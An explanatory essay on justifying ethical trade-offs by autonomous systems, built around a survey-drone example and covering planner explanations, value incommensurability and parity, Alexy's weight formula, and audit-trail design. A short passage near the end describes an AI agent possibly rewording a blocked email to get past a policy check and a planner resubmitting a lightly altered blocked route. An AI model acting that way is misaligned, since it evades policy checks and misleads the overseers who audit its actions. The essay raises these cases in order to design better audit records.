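- The main technique they use for numerical data captures only linear relationships, so it can overlook a harm that stays low and then rises steeply.
- The number of strategies depends on how the analyst encodes the plans. DARTSim had three clusters when the data described actions in categories and five when it described them as numbers. The researchers used three, because the categories represented the actions more directly.
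- People wrote the labels. "Risk-taker" invites a different reaction from "target-finding", though either would fit the same plans.
- The share of runs in a cluster reflects how the researchers sampled the weights, so 81.5% does not mean that a real fleet would take risks on 81.5% of its missions.

They also acknowledge that the plots take expertise to read, and they did not test whether stakeholders could use them. For their robot example, generating the plans took about 43 seconds on a laptop, and drawing the plots took another 20. They intend the method for training people to set weights and do not expect a system to run it continuously.

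For the survey drone, such a summary could support the choice of weights before the season starts, but it could not justify a particular flight. A plan grouped under "wildlife-friendly" because it resembled forty others might still pass low over the only occupied nest on the route.

### Planners that learn their trade-offs

The methods described so far work only if the software can list the attributes and solve the problem again. Many newer systems use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The finished program often contains no readable comparison of options.

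*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that explains a reinforcement learning program's decision by finding a similar situation in which the program would have acted differently. The researchers tested it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which the program moves bikes between five stations. All four of the library's methods found an explanation for 99 of the 100 situations tested. The fastest method took less than a millisecond per explanation after long training, but 18% of the situations it offered were impossible, for instance because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The other three produced only possible situations but took from about 35 seconds to over three minutes per explanation.

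An answer of this kind shows when the system would have acted differently, as in "the drone would have flown plan A if its expected disturbances had been below 3.7", but not what it gave up. The bike program's reward subtracts 100 for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike moved, so one missing bike counts as much as moving 10,000 bikes. A user could read many such answers without learning that ratio, which is the trade-off. The evaluation used only technical measures and had no human participants.

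*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) directly examines trade-offs made by a program trained on several objectives. The method records the program's behaviour and sorts short stretches of it into groups. It then trains copies of the program, each with one group left out, and measures how each objective changes. If removing a behaviour improves one objective and harms another, that behaviour was probably part of how the program made the trade-off. For a simulated running robot that balances speed against energy use, this can show that long leaps increase speed but use more energy.

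The measurements come from smaller copies trained to imitate the original, so they are indirect evidence about the original's reasons. The experiments covered three simulated robots with objectives such as speed and energy, but no ethical objectives. Rajapakse and colleagues say that there is little work on explaining multi-objective learning, and that most of it helps people select a finished program. For ethical trade-offs, a system that compares explicit options by explicit weights is currently much easier to justify than one that learned how to balance its objectives.

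### The objection that "not worth it" only restates the weights

A planner that minimises a weighted sum rejects each alternative for having a higher total. Saying that an alternative's advantages were "not worth" its drawbacks only restates this calculation in words. A farmer can learn from this explanation that a nest counts as much as three points of coverage, but not why it should.

The objection is correct within its scope. *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, which presents an early version of the method by Sukkerd's group, describes the method's output as a "contrastive justification" of why a behaviour is best "with respect to the planning objectives". This justification takes the objectives as given, so the case for them has to come from somewhere else, as with the nests-first rule.

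The usual reply is that the sentence lets people challenge the weights. Few residents could say whether 3 is the right weight for a nest, but many more could judge whether surveying another 16% of the reserve would be worth five more disturbed nests and eight more minutes of footage. Those who disagree with the drone's choice have found a fault in the weights without doing any arithmetic.

A system could also learn from such a disagreement. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012) propose using explanation "in reverse". The user states which of two outcomes she prefers and why, and the software adjusts its model of her preferences until it would give the same explanation. If a resident preferred plan A because "one survey a year is enough, so do it properly", the model would have to treat coverage differently and perhaps add the number of flights as a new value.

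Contrasts also let an auditor check whether the drone's stated reasons are consistent, which the objection overlooks. Let a, n and f be the weights on area, nests and footage. If the drone preferred B to A because of a weighted sum, then 5n + 8f must be greater than 16a. An auditor can work this out without seeing the weights. Suppose a week later the drone accepts the same five extra disturbances and eight extra minutes in return for only ten points of coverage. This requires 5n + 8f to be less than 10a, and no positive weights satisfy both conditions. Either someone changed the weights in between, or at least one of the stated reasons was not the real one.

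A change of weights need not be suspicious. *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* (Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser, 2022) presents initial work on adjusting both weights and constraints while a system runs. But the operator would then need a reason for the change, and "not worth it" does not explain why the weights changed.

The reply therefore shows that contrasts are useful to critics, but the weights still need their own defence. For the nest weight, that defence might be a conservation guideline, or the record of a meeting at which residents and biologists compared similar plans. It matters when the operator set the weights, as well as who had the authority to set them. An operator who wanted plan A could look at the totals, raise the area weight to 1.5 and write an equally fluent sentence explaining why B's advantages were not worth its gaps in coverage.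 The calculation would be correct and the stated weights would be the ones the planner used, but the operator would have chosen them to make plan A win.

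## When values share no common scale

With a nest weight of 3, one disturbed nest counts the same as three percentage points of coverage, which assumes that both can be measured on one scale. Autili and colleagues call conflicts among human, societal and environmental values "often incommensurable", and they want systems to negotiate over such values without combining them into a single utility function. Existing negotiation software is mostly built on the assumption that preferences share a scale. They list as an open question how a system should resolve conflicts between values that don't share one, and how anyone could tell whether the result was fair.

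### No common unit and no ranking

Two things are incommensurable when no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, points out that things can be incommensurable and still comparable. No unit measures both justice and mercy, yet a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy in not writing a ticket. Incomparable things, however, are always incommensurable, because anything that shares a unit can be ranked.

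The same goes for the drone. A flight that startled the whole colony to gain one percentage point of coverage would be worse than plan B, and we can see this without deciding how much coverage a nest is worth. But if nests and coverage are incommensurable, the weight of 3 doesn't measure anything. In that case, Chang thinks, methods that add up costs and benefits are crude heuristics at best.

Things can also be compared only in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy, but they are not simply worse. Likewise, "Is plan B better than plan A?" is incomplete without a phrase such as "for the bird survey" or "for the reserve's purposes under its licence". A biologist and a resident who give opposite answers may be answering different questions, so the record should state which question the drone's operator was answering.

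### The small-improvement argument and parity

The small-improvement argument is the usual reason given for thinking that some options cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. But a small pay rise for the lawyer doesn't seem to do so, and therefore the careers are not equally good either.

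Applied to the drone, the argument runs:

1. Neither plan A nor plan B is better than the other.
2. Plan A+, which is plan A except that it misses 3.9% of the area instead of 4%, is better than plan A.
3. Plan A+ is not better than plan B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because any improvement on A would then beat B.

Anyone with firm weights will reject the first premise, since B beat A by seven points in the weighted comparison. The argument is meant for people who have considered the nests, the footage and the coverage and still can't say that either plan is better.

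Some philosophers think such cases show only that our words are vague. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, it may be neither true nor false that plan A is better for the reserve. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields differ too much for "equally creative" to be right, but their creativity can still be compared.

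Chang argues for this with a chain of ever less creative sculptors, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Each step along the chain is small, and Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. Michelangelo must therefore be comparable with Mozart too. In the drone example, the chain would consist of versions of plan A that each miss a little more area, until one misses 20% and is clearly worse than B.

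Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits vagueness in "is comparable with". Similarly, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The objection seems logically strong to me, though it leaves open whether parity exists. For an audit, the dispute matters less than distinguishing all of these cases from plain ignorance.

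With the earlier weights, plan A's total is between 23 and 41, depending on how many nests it would disturb, and plan B's total is 25. A better bird count could remove this overlap, so the overlap doesn't show that the plans are on a par. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges cannot represent parity at all. If A and B are on a par, people could know every figure exactly and still find neither plan better.

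A planner that adds up weighted scores can never report that two plans are neither equal nor ranked, because any two totals are either equal or one is higher. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* says that most AI systems are built on the same assumption about options. Engineers could relax it by giving the planner a range of weights that stakeholders find reasonable, and having it rank one plan above another only if that plan comes out better under every weight in the range. If the weight on missed area could be anything from 1 to 2, neither A nor B would count as better, because their order reverses at 1.44.

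### Whether such a choice can be justified

A sceptic can turn unranked options into an argument against the whole idea of justifying trade-offs:

1. A choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every rival.
2. Some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to their rivals.
3. So some choices cannot be justified.

One reply is to weaken the first premise, since it may be enough that no rival is better, in which case the drone could fly either A or B. Chang calls this view "maximalism", treats it as the main rival to her own, and finds that it lacks intuitive support. I think the weaker standard is acceptable for an operator defending herself against the charge that she chose wrongly, but it doesn't explain why B was chosen over A, because the same defence would have worked for A.

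Chang accepts that justification requires comparison, but counts parity as a way of comparing. On her account, the second premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, because options on a par have been compared. Unlike the first reply, this requires operators who claim that A and B are on a par to show that they compared the two on what matters. Operators who call the options incomparable could use the word as an excuse for not trying to compare them.

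The remaining reply is that a fair procedure, such as a vote or a draw, can justify a choice that comparison leaves open. Chang's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject gives a reason for caution. The judge of a piano competition cannot defend giving the prize to Anastice by saying that she played the judge's favourite Chopin, because the prize is for musical talent and Beatrice may have more of it. Similarly, a draw between plans A and B has nothing to do with birds or cameras. It can usefully show a disappointed resident that the operator treated her fairly, but if B wins, the record should not say that B was the better plan.

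An accurate entry for such a case would record that neither plan was better, what each would have lost, and how the operator or the system chose between them. People often want more from a justification, but this one still rules out many choices, including plan D, which is worse than B on every measure.

### Why no weights select plan C

Plan C is awkward for weighted sums even if every value does share a scale. To see why no positive weights select it, although it is Pareto-optimal, take the point halfway between A and B:

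| | Area missed (%) | Expected nest disturbances | Identifiable footage (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Plan B | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Midpoint of A and B | 12 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Plan C | 13 | 4 | 6 |

The midpoint is better than C on area and nests and equal on footage, so its weighted total is lower than C's for any positive weights. The midpoint's total is the average of the totals for A and B, which cannot both be above their average. At least one of A and B therefore always beats C.

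The acceptable weights run from 1 to 2. At 1, C scores 31 and beats A, which scores 32. At 2, C scores 44 and beats B, which scores 45. So neither A nor B beats C at every acceptable weight, yet at each weight at least one of them does. C is permitted if the drone may fly any plan that no single rival beats across the whole range, but forbidden if a plan must be best under at least one acceptable weight.

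The drone could approximate the midpoint by alternating between plans A and B, although no single plan achieves it. Over many flights it would average 12% missed, 3.5 disturbances and 6 minutes, which looks better than flying C every time. It is better if averages are what matter, but they may not be. If terns desert a colony after more than five disturbances in one flight, a later quiet flight does not make up for flying plan A.

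That would be a reason to use limits instead of weights. Suppose the operator allows at most 15% missed area, 5 expected disturbances and 8 minutes of identifiable footage. Plan A exceeds the limits on disturbances and footage, and B and D miss too much area, so only C remains.

Another rule looks for the plan whose worst loss is smallest. Once D has dropped out, give the best of the three remaining plans a loss of 0 on each measure and the worst a loss of 1:

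| Plan | Loss on area | Loss on nests | Loss on footage | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

C wins again because it is not the worst plan on any measure. Both rules have weaknesses, though. Under the coverage limit, a plan that misses 15.1% fails however good it is otherwise. If the limit were 20%, B would pass as well and the operator would need a further rule. The worst-loss rule depends on which plans are on the list and on their exact figures. If plan A disturbed only three nests, the low end of its range, C would disturb the most. Every plan would then have a worst loss of 1, and the rule could not choose between them.

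The same forecasts therefore support three different plans:

| Selection rule | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Widest coverage | A |
| Fewest nest disturbances | B |
| Lowest weighted total (weights 1, 3 and 1) | B |
| Limits of 15, 5 and 8 | C |
| Smallest worst loss | C |

The form of the rule is itself an ethical choice and needs its own justification. A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another, which is questionable when the data benefits researchers but the camera records residents. Limits assume that some losses are too large for any gain to make up for. The worst-loss rule assumes that no single interest should bear most of the loss. The operator should choose the rule, like the weights, before seeing the plans, because otherwise she can pick a rule that selects whichever of A, B and C she prefers.

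### The proportionality test

Courts have to weigh privacy against free speech or health against liberty, and they rarely have a common unit. Many use a proportionality test to decide whether a measure that interferes with a right is acceptable. The test has three stages:

- Suitability: the measure must actually promote a legitimate aim.
- Necessity: no less harmful measure may achieve the aim equally well.
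- Balancing: the importance of the aim must justify the harm.

Plan A is suitable if somebody will use the extra data. Whether it is necessary depends on how the operator describes the aim. If the aim is to miss no more than 4% of the area, A is necessary because no other admissible plan achieves it. If the survey would be just as useful with 15% missed, A is unnecessary because C also achieves the aim, with fewer disturbances and less footage. An operator could pass this stage by writing the aim to fit her favourite plan, so an auditor should ask where the coverage target came from.

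If A passes, its harm must be balanced against its benefit. *On Balancing and Subsumption*, by the German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003), gives the rule that the greater the harm to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy rates each side as light, moderate or serious. In one of his examples, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages.

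Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious interference with free expression. It rated the first insult as moderate at most, because the magazine had given many people joke birth names in the same piece. It therefore found damages for that insult disproportionate. It considered the second insult a serious breach of the officer's rights because it was humiliating, so it saw no flaw in a judgment against the magazine. Insults and damages have no common unit, but the court could give reasons for each rating, and a critic can dispute those reasons one at a time.

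Alexy answers the objection that values are incommensurable by saying that courts compare how important each interference is from the point of view of the constitution. That importance is a covering consideration in Chang's sense. A nature reserve has no constitution, so the operator would have to find another shared point of view, perhaps the purposes stated in its licence. If residents and biologists reject it, the ratings lose their common basis.

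Alexy also expresses the balancing stage as a weight formula. For nests against coverage it reads:

W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously flying A instead of B would harm the nests, and I₂ is how seriously flying B instead of A would harm the survey. W₁ and W₂ are the importance of the two principles apart from this case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence on each side. Light, moderate and serious count as 1, 2 and 4, and reliability is 1 if the evidence is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is not evidently false. A result above 1 favours the nests and therefore plan B, and a result below 1 favours plan A.

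Suppose the reserve's advisers rate five more disturbed nests as serious and the loss of 16 points of coverage as moderate, and consider the two principles equally important in general. If all the evidence were certain, W would be 4/2 = 2, and the drone should fly B. But A's forecast runs from 3 to 9, so the advisers rate that evidence as only plausible. This lowers W to (4 × ½)/2 = 1, a stalemate.

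Alexy says that in a stalemate, balancing determines no result and leaves discretion. Someone still has to decide which side a stalemate favours. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the usual definition of proportionality favours the government, but this is a substantive choice that the structure of the test doesn't settle. A conservation agency might reasonably want ties to be resolved in favour of protecting the nests. It might also object that the formula gives uncertain harm less weight, even though the forecast could just as easily be too low as too high.

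Critics say that such a formula hides judgement behind numbers. The advisers' case bears them out, because nothing in the words "light", "moderate" and "serious" requires the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Keeping every rating and the reliability of ½, but changing the numbers, gives every possible result:

| Light, moderate, serious | W | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | (4 × ½)/2 = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 2, 3 | (3 × ½)/2 = 0.75 | Plan A |
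| 1, 3, 9 | (9 × ½)/3 = 1.5 | Plan B |

Alexy uses numbers that grow increasingly fast because he thinks rights become increasingly hard to override as the interference becomes more severe. On his finer nine-step scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub gives the prisoner's freedom a weight of 256. His reason counts against the scale 1, 2, 3, but it gives no basis for choosing between 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 9.

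His main defence is that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument whose real premises are judgements. He denies that courts can measure interferences on a fine scale, and the formula at least lists the judgements that somebody has to defend. This defence works well for judges, who write opinions and can ignore the arithmetic, but less well for a drone, whose software computes W and acts on the result. If the two sides differ only in how serious the harm is, the choice of scale doesn't matter, because "serious" outweighs "moderate" on all three. It can change the result once the formula multiplies seriousness by reliability, so in those cases the record should keep the ratings in words and show whether another scale would have changed the plan.

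The formula can also reveal a rating that nobody wrote down. The German court called the evidence for a cannabis ban plausible and upheld the ban. Alexy infers that the court cannot have rated the interference with liberty as serious, because W would then have been at least 4/(4 × ½) = 2. In the same way, if the drone flew A although its record listed the forecast as certain and the loss of coverage as moderate, an auditor could infer that the operator must have rated the disturbance as moderate or less.

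### Arguments and the audiences that accept them

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon compares values without using numbers. In his framework, each argument promotes a value, and arguments attack one another. An audience is defined by its ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

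The choice between A and B gives three arguments:

- Coverage: fly A, because it surveys 16 points more of the area. This promotes data quality.
- Nests: fly B, because it spares five nests. This promotes wildlife.
- Footage: fly B, because it records eight fewer minutes of residents. This promotes privacy.

The coverage argument and the other two attack each other because the drone can't fly both plans. For an audience that ranks data quality highest, both attacks on the coverage argument fail, and plan A is acceptable. An audience that ranks wildlife or privacy highest accepts plan B, because the coverage argument cannot defeat at least one of the arguments for it. Plan A is therefore acceptable under two of the six possible rankings of the three values. Bench-Capon calls an argument subjectively acceptable if at least one audience can accept it and objectively acceptable if every audience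 must.

Bench-Capon treats a fact as if it promoted a value that every audience ranks highest, so no audience can reject it by preferring another value. If the last chicks have left the nests, the argument about the nests fails even for an audience that ranks conservation highest. That audience then has to say how it ranks data against privacy, which it may never have considered.

Some conclusions hold for every audience. In one of his examples, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. Carla's right to her property counts against this, but if Hal compensates her, he has not infringed that right. Both "Hal may take the insulin" and "Hal must compensate Carla" are then acceptable whether an audience ranks life or property higher. Further arguments can change this result, for instance that Hal may be too poor to pay. The drone's privacy dispute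 might be resolved similarly. If the drone can reliably blur faces before storing the video, the footage argument fails for every audience, and only wildlife and data remain to be ranked.

This kind of justification suits an auditor because it shows exactly which preference the decision depended on. A farmer who reads "We flew B because we rank wildlife above data quality" can disagree with the ranking, though the statement doesn't show that people accept it. The justification also doesn't require anyone to claim that a nest is worth three points of coverage.

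The drawback is that the framework ignores how much each plan affects a value. An audience that ranks wildlife first must reject plan A even if it would disturb only one extra nest, unless someone revises the argument. The framework also lets each argument promote only one value, which can leave out the case for B. In the weighted comparison, coverage outweighed nests and footage separately, but not together. An audience that put data first for that reason would accept A, although B is better by its own weights. *Preference-based argumentation* generalises the framework to arguments that promote several values. Alexy's formula has the same problem in its basic form because it compares two principles at a time, and he says that it needs further elaboration to handle more.

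### How permissible choices can lead to a worse plan

Parity creates a problem that doesn't show up in any single record. Suppose a planner saves time by comparing the current plan with only one new candidate. It starts with plan B and the next week considers C, which covers seven points more but has three more expected disturbances and four more minutes of footage. The operator judges the two to be on a par and adopts C because researchers have asked for more data. A week later the planner offers D, which covers nine points less than C but has two fewer expected disturbances and three fewer minutes of footage. She judges C and D to be on a par too, and adopts D for the sake of the birds. D is now in place even though it covers two points less than B, with one more expected disturbance and one more minute of footage.

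The drone now misses more of the area, disturbs more nests and films more of the residents than it did under B. Each change had a reason, and neither broke a rule. But parity is not transitive, so B can be on a par with C, and C with D, while B is better than D. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this makes parity a considerable challenge for robots, beyond the general difficulty of comparing values.

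No positive weights favour both C over B and D over C, so the consistency check described earlier would catch an operator who justified both changes by fixed weights. But an operator who calls the options "on a par" doesn't commit to any weights, so her two entries don't contradict each other, and an auditor who reads them separately has no grounds for objection.

The remedy is to compare each new plan with the plans the system has recently given up, as well as with the current one. Plan D would fail that check against B. The system can still have a good reason to accept D, for example if a worn battery has made B infeasible, but the record then has to show that B was no longer available.

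The wording of the Pareto test matters here too. Many writers replace its "at least as good" with the similar-sounding "not worse". Hedden shows that if some things are on a par, the looser wording can produce cycles in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first, so a planner that used it could discard every plan it had.

Harm can also build up when the plan never changes. Plan C is expected to cause four disturbances per flight, which is within the limit of five, but over twenty flights in a season that would mean eighty. If the same few nests are disturbed each time, the birds may abandon them, even though each flight's record would show that it stayed within its limits.

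## What the audit trail must contain

An audit trail is the ordered, protected series of decision records from which an outsider can reconstruct and test a system's decisions. An outsider can see the eighty disturbances that plan C would cause in a season only by reading all twenty flight records together, and can check plan D against plan B only if the operator kept B's scores after she gave B up. Autili and colleagues want each ethical adaptation to leave an explicit record of the preferences, constraints and circumstances that motivated it. They don't specify the contents further, and they leave open how to keep decisions traceable to people's input over a long period.

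### Events, provenance and rationale

"Logging" can mean recording quite different things:

- An event log records what happened. At 06:41 the planner returned plan B, and at 06:45 the drone took off.
- Provenance records where data came from. The forecast of one disturbed nest came from version 2.1 of the disturbance model, which used a nest count from 11 May.
- A rationale records why the system made its choice. Plan B had the lowest weighted total, under weights that the reserve approved in March.

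Without the event log, an auditor cannot tell whether the drone flew plan B. It might have flown plan A's route even if the argument for B is sound. Without provenance, she cannot tell whether the forecast came from a model built for another species, or which other flights used the same faulty nest count. Without the rationale, she cannot tell which rule picked B. The weighted sum and the nests-first rule both pick it, and a planner that flies whichever plan it finishes first might too, but these would behave differently on the next flight.

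In *Cronista*, Reynolds, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021) use provenance to trace a fault they planted in a simulated traffic-light controller built as a MAPE-K loop. Their software stores a graph that links each piece of data to the activity that produced it and the program responsible, using the standard W3C PROV vocabulary. The fault made the lights change too often. Working backwards through the graph, they found that the execute step had ended a phase on an instruction from the plan step, which had relied on a count of five jammed lanes, although the junction had only four lane detectors. The activity that produced the count was missing the line of code that reset it to zero.

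The graph links the count to the change of lights, which an ordinary log might not have done. But it would not show a pedestrian who thought that jammed cars got too much priority why the designers had chosen that priority. *Pollard* (2026), a control system for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), is explicitly limited in a similar way. It records how an action came about but does not infer a justification for it.

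Bencomo and colleagues say an explanation needs to cover what the system did, how that served its requirements, and the earlier adaptations that led to it, which they summarize as "why = {what, how, history}". In their vacuum cleaner example, a developer with enough time and knowledge of the code could have worked out from debugging output why the robot had stopped cleaning at night, whereas support staff could use a trace written in terms of requirements.

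### A decision record for plan B

The record below covers the choice of plan B by weighted sum. It uses the scores and weights from earlier, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and context | 14 May 2026, 06:41:07; breeding season; battery 91%; wind 4 m/s | Shows which rules and conditions applied |
| Rules and software | Rule set 12; planner 3.4.1; disturbance model 2.1 | Lets an auditor rerun the same calculation |
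| Options generated | A, B, C, D and E, with routes and scores; search limited to 20 seconds | Shows what the drone turned down and how hard it looked |
| Exclusions | E: would fly at 150 m above ground, limit 120 m, no permit on file; 14 points of coverage lost | Lets a critic dispute the ground for excluding it |
| Evidence | Disturbances: model 2.1 with a nest count three days old; A 6 (3 to 9), B 1, C 4, D 2. Footage: map of houses from January. Missed area: flight simulation | Shows how far to trust the scores |
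| Selection rule and authority | Lowest total of missed area × 1, disturbances × 3 and footage × 1; approved by the reserve's director on 2 March | Shows who answers for the priorities |
| Result | B, with 25 (C 31, D 31, A 32); leaves 16 points more of the area unsurveyed than A | States the choice and the loss accepted |
| Closest rejected option | A: wins if the area weight is above 1.44 or its disturbances are below 3.7 | Shows how easily the choice could have changed |
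| Human intervention | Notice sent to the duty operator at 06:41:09; no veto before take-off; no sign that she opened it | Separates approval from silence |
| Later outcome (added 15 May) | 21% missed; 2 nests disturbed, counted by the conservation agency; 3 minutes of footage | Tests the forecasts |

A record this complete also lets an auditor find weaknesses. The model produced a range for plan A but only single figures for the others, so they would ask how uncertain the forecast for plan B was. The map of houses was four months old, and a new house on the route might explain the extra minute of footage.

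An audit trail can easily omit rejected options. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a record of an agent that sent an email with human approval. The record leaves out that a policy check had blocked the agent's first, different email, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent its original email or changed it to get round the policy. The drone's planner could similarly resubmit a blocked route with a slightly different camera angle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents log rejected plans, and *Pollard* keeps each refused action in its record. Neither measure reveals options that the planner never generated, so the drone's record includes the time limit on its search.

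The record should identify the exact rule behind each exclusion. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each record lists the policy clauses that produced the decision, so policy writers can trace a disputed decision to the clause responsible.

The "closest rejected option" should be the plan that a small, plausible change would rank first, which here is A. Plans C and D have totals closer to B's than A does, but with these forecasts no positive weights would select them.

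The trail must include the approval of the weights, because the calculation alone does not show that anyone authorised them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a ledger that joins technical provenance with approvals, waivers and attestations, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. If the drone revised its own weights during the season, the director's approval would cover only the procedure for revising them. The entry would then also have to show the feedback that triggered the revision.

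The entry for human intervention can easily overstate what a person did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that claims "a person approves every external email". For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching entry. The email therefore broke the firm's own policy, which required a permission from that server. The confirmation showed only that something had happened under a user's account, and even a valid permission would not have shown what the person understood. In the drone's audit trail, "operator did not object" would be misleading if the operator had never opened the notice.

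The outcome needs its own dated entry, because the drone's choice should be judged on the information available at 06:41. If the model predicted one disturbed nest and there were two, that means little after a single flight, but the same gap on twenty flights would show that the model is biased.

### The ethical black box and its successors

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. It would store all relevant data, including the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision before an accident.

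*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea of an ethical black box into a draft open standard, version 0.1. The recorder holds one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the stored data, and a long series of operational records. An operational record can contain motor positions, sensor readings, battery level, camera images and commands from users. In the draft's example, the recorder stores motor and sensor values every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

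One optional field holds a four-digit decision code followed by a reason. The reason may be blank, and the draft's example is "obstacle detected". The drone could store "lowest weighted total" there, but the draft has no standard fields for rejected options, weights or the person who approved them. A manufacturer would have to put these in the fields reserved for its own use.

The design suits accident investigation better than complaints about trade-offs. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records, so the record of a flight in May might be gone by the time a resident complains about it in September. Each record has a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but not a deliberate change by someone who recalculates the checksum.

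Newer proposals for AI agents would record reasons in more detail. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record with separate fields for intent, observation and inference at every step, plus successive versions of the plan and the grounds for each revision. An auditor could use these fields to find every flight on which the drone changed its plan because of nesting birds. If a language model fills in the "intent" field, though, the text may be a rationalisation. The drone's weights are a more reliable rationale because the planner used them in its calculation.

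### Replaying the decision

To replay a decision, an auditor reruns it from its record and checks that the same result comes out. For plan B she would:

1. Load rule set 12 and planner 3.4.1.
2. Enter the five plans with their recorded scores.
3. Apply the height limit, which should remove plan E.
4. Calculate the totals with the recorded weights.
5. Compare the result with the record, which gives B a total of 25.

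She can also use the replay to test the stated reasons by changing one input. If she lowers plan A's disturbances from 6 to 3, its total falls to 23, so the planner should switch to A.

This replay does not recompute the forecasts. A deeper one would rerun the disturbance model from the nest count and flight routes, which requires the operator to have kept the model and its inputs. Neither replay tests whether the weights were right or the nest count was accurate, and both will usually repeat any mistake in the program they rerun.

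If the planner chooses randomly between tied plans, the audit trail must contain the seed, the starting value from which computers usually generate random numbers, so that the draw can be repeated. An operator could still try different seeds until her favourite plan won and record only the last one. An outside party, such as the conservation agency, could prevent this by supplying the seed. Storing a seed doesn't make the choice repeatable if the planner takes the first plan to finish, because the winner may depend on how busy the processor was.

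If the drone updates its disturbance model after every flight, the July version, given May's data, may make different forecasts and pick a different plan. The operator therefore has to keep each version of the model that made a decision. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists what a record may need when a learned model decides which path a process takes: the model and its version, the exact input and how software prepared it, the settings, the estimated uncertainty, the decision rule and the action that followed.

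*An outside model.* The drone's software might send a description of each plan to another company's language model to predict how residents would react. The model can give different answers to the same question, and the company may change or withdraw it. If the drone stores the exact answer, the auditor can use it in the replay to check whether B followed from it, but she can't learn why the model gave it. If the model is still available, she could repeat the question a hundred times to see whether the stored answer was typical. For decisions that people are likely to dispute, these limits are a good reason to use a model that the operator can keep a copy of.

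### How a hash chain protects the records

A replay is reliable only if the record it starts from is accurate, and the operator controls that record. A hash chain makes later changes to that record detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string.

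*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its chain in the following way:

1. Each new entry receives the next number in sequence.
2. The software copies the previous entry's hash into the new entry.
3. It calculates the new entry's own hash from that copy, the number and the contents.
4. To verify the log, a program repeats these calculations from the first entry onwards and reports the first one that does not match.

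If rₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function, then:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

With invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer), the drone's log might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan B chosen, area weight 1 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Take-off at 06:45 | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | Two nests disturbed | b90a | 42f7 |

If someone later changes the area weight in entry 1 to 1.2, the hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 1d55. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the check fails.

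An operator who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every hash after the change, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the conservation agency received 42f7 on the evening of 15 May, a rewritten chain would end in a different value and the agency would notice. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) periodically writes such a value to a public blockchain, but any outside party that the operator does not control could hold it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that a log run by the organisation under audit may show tampering, but that outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

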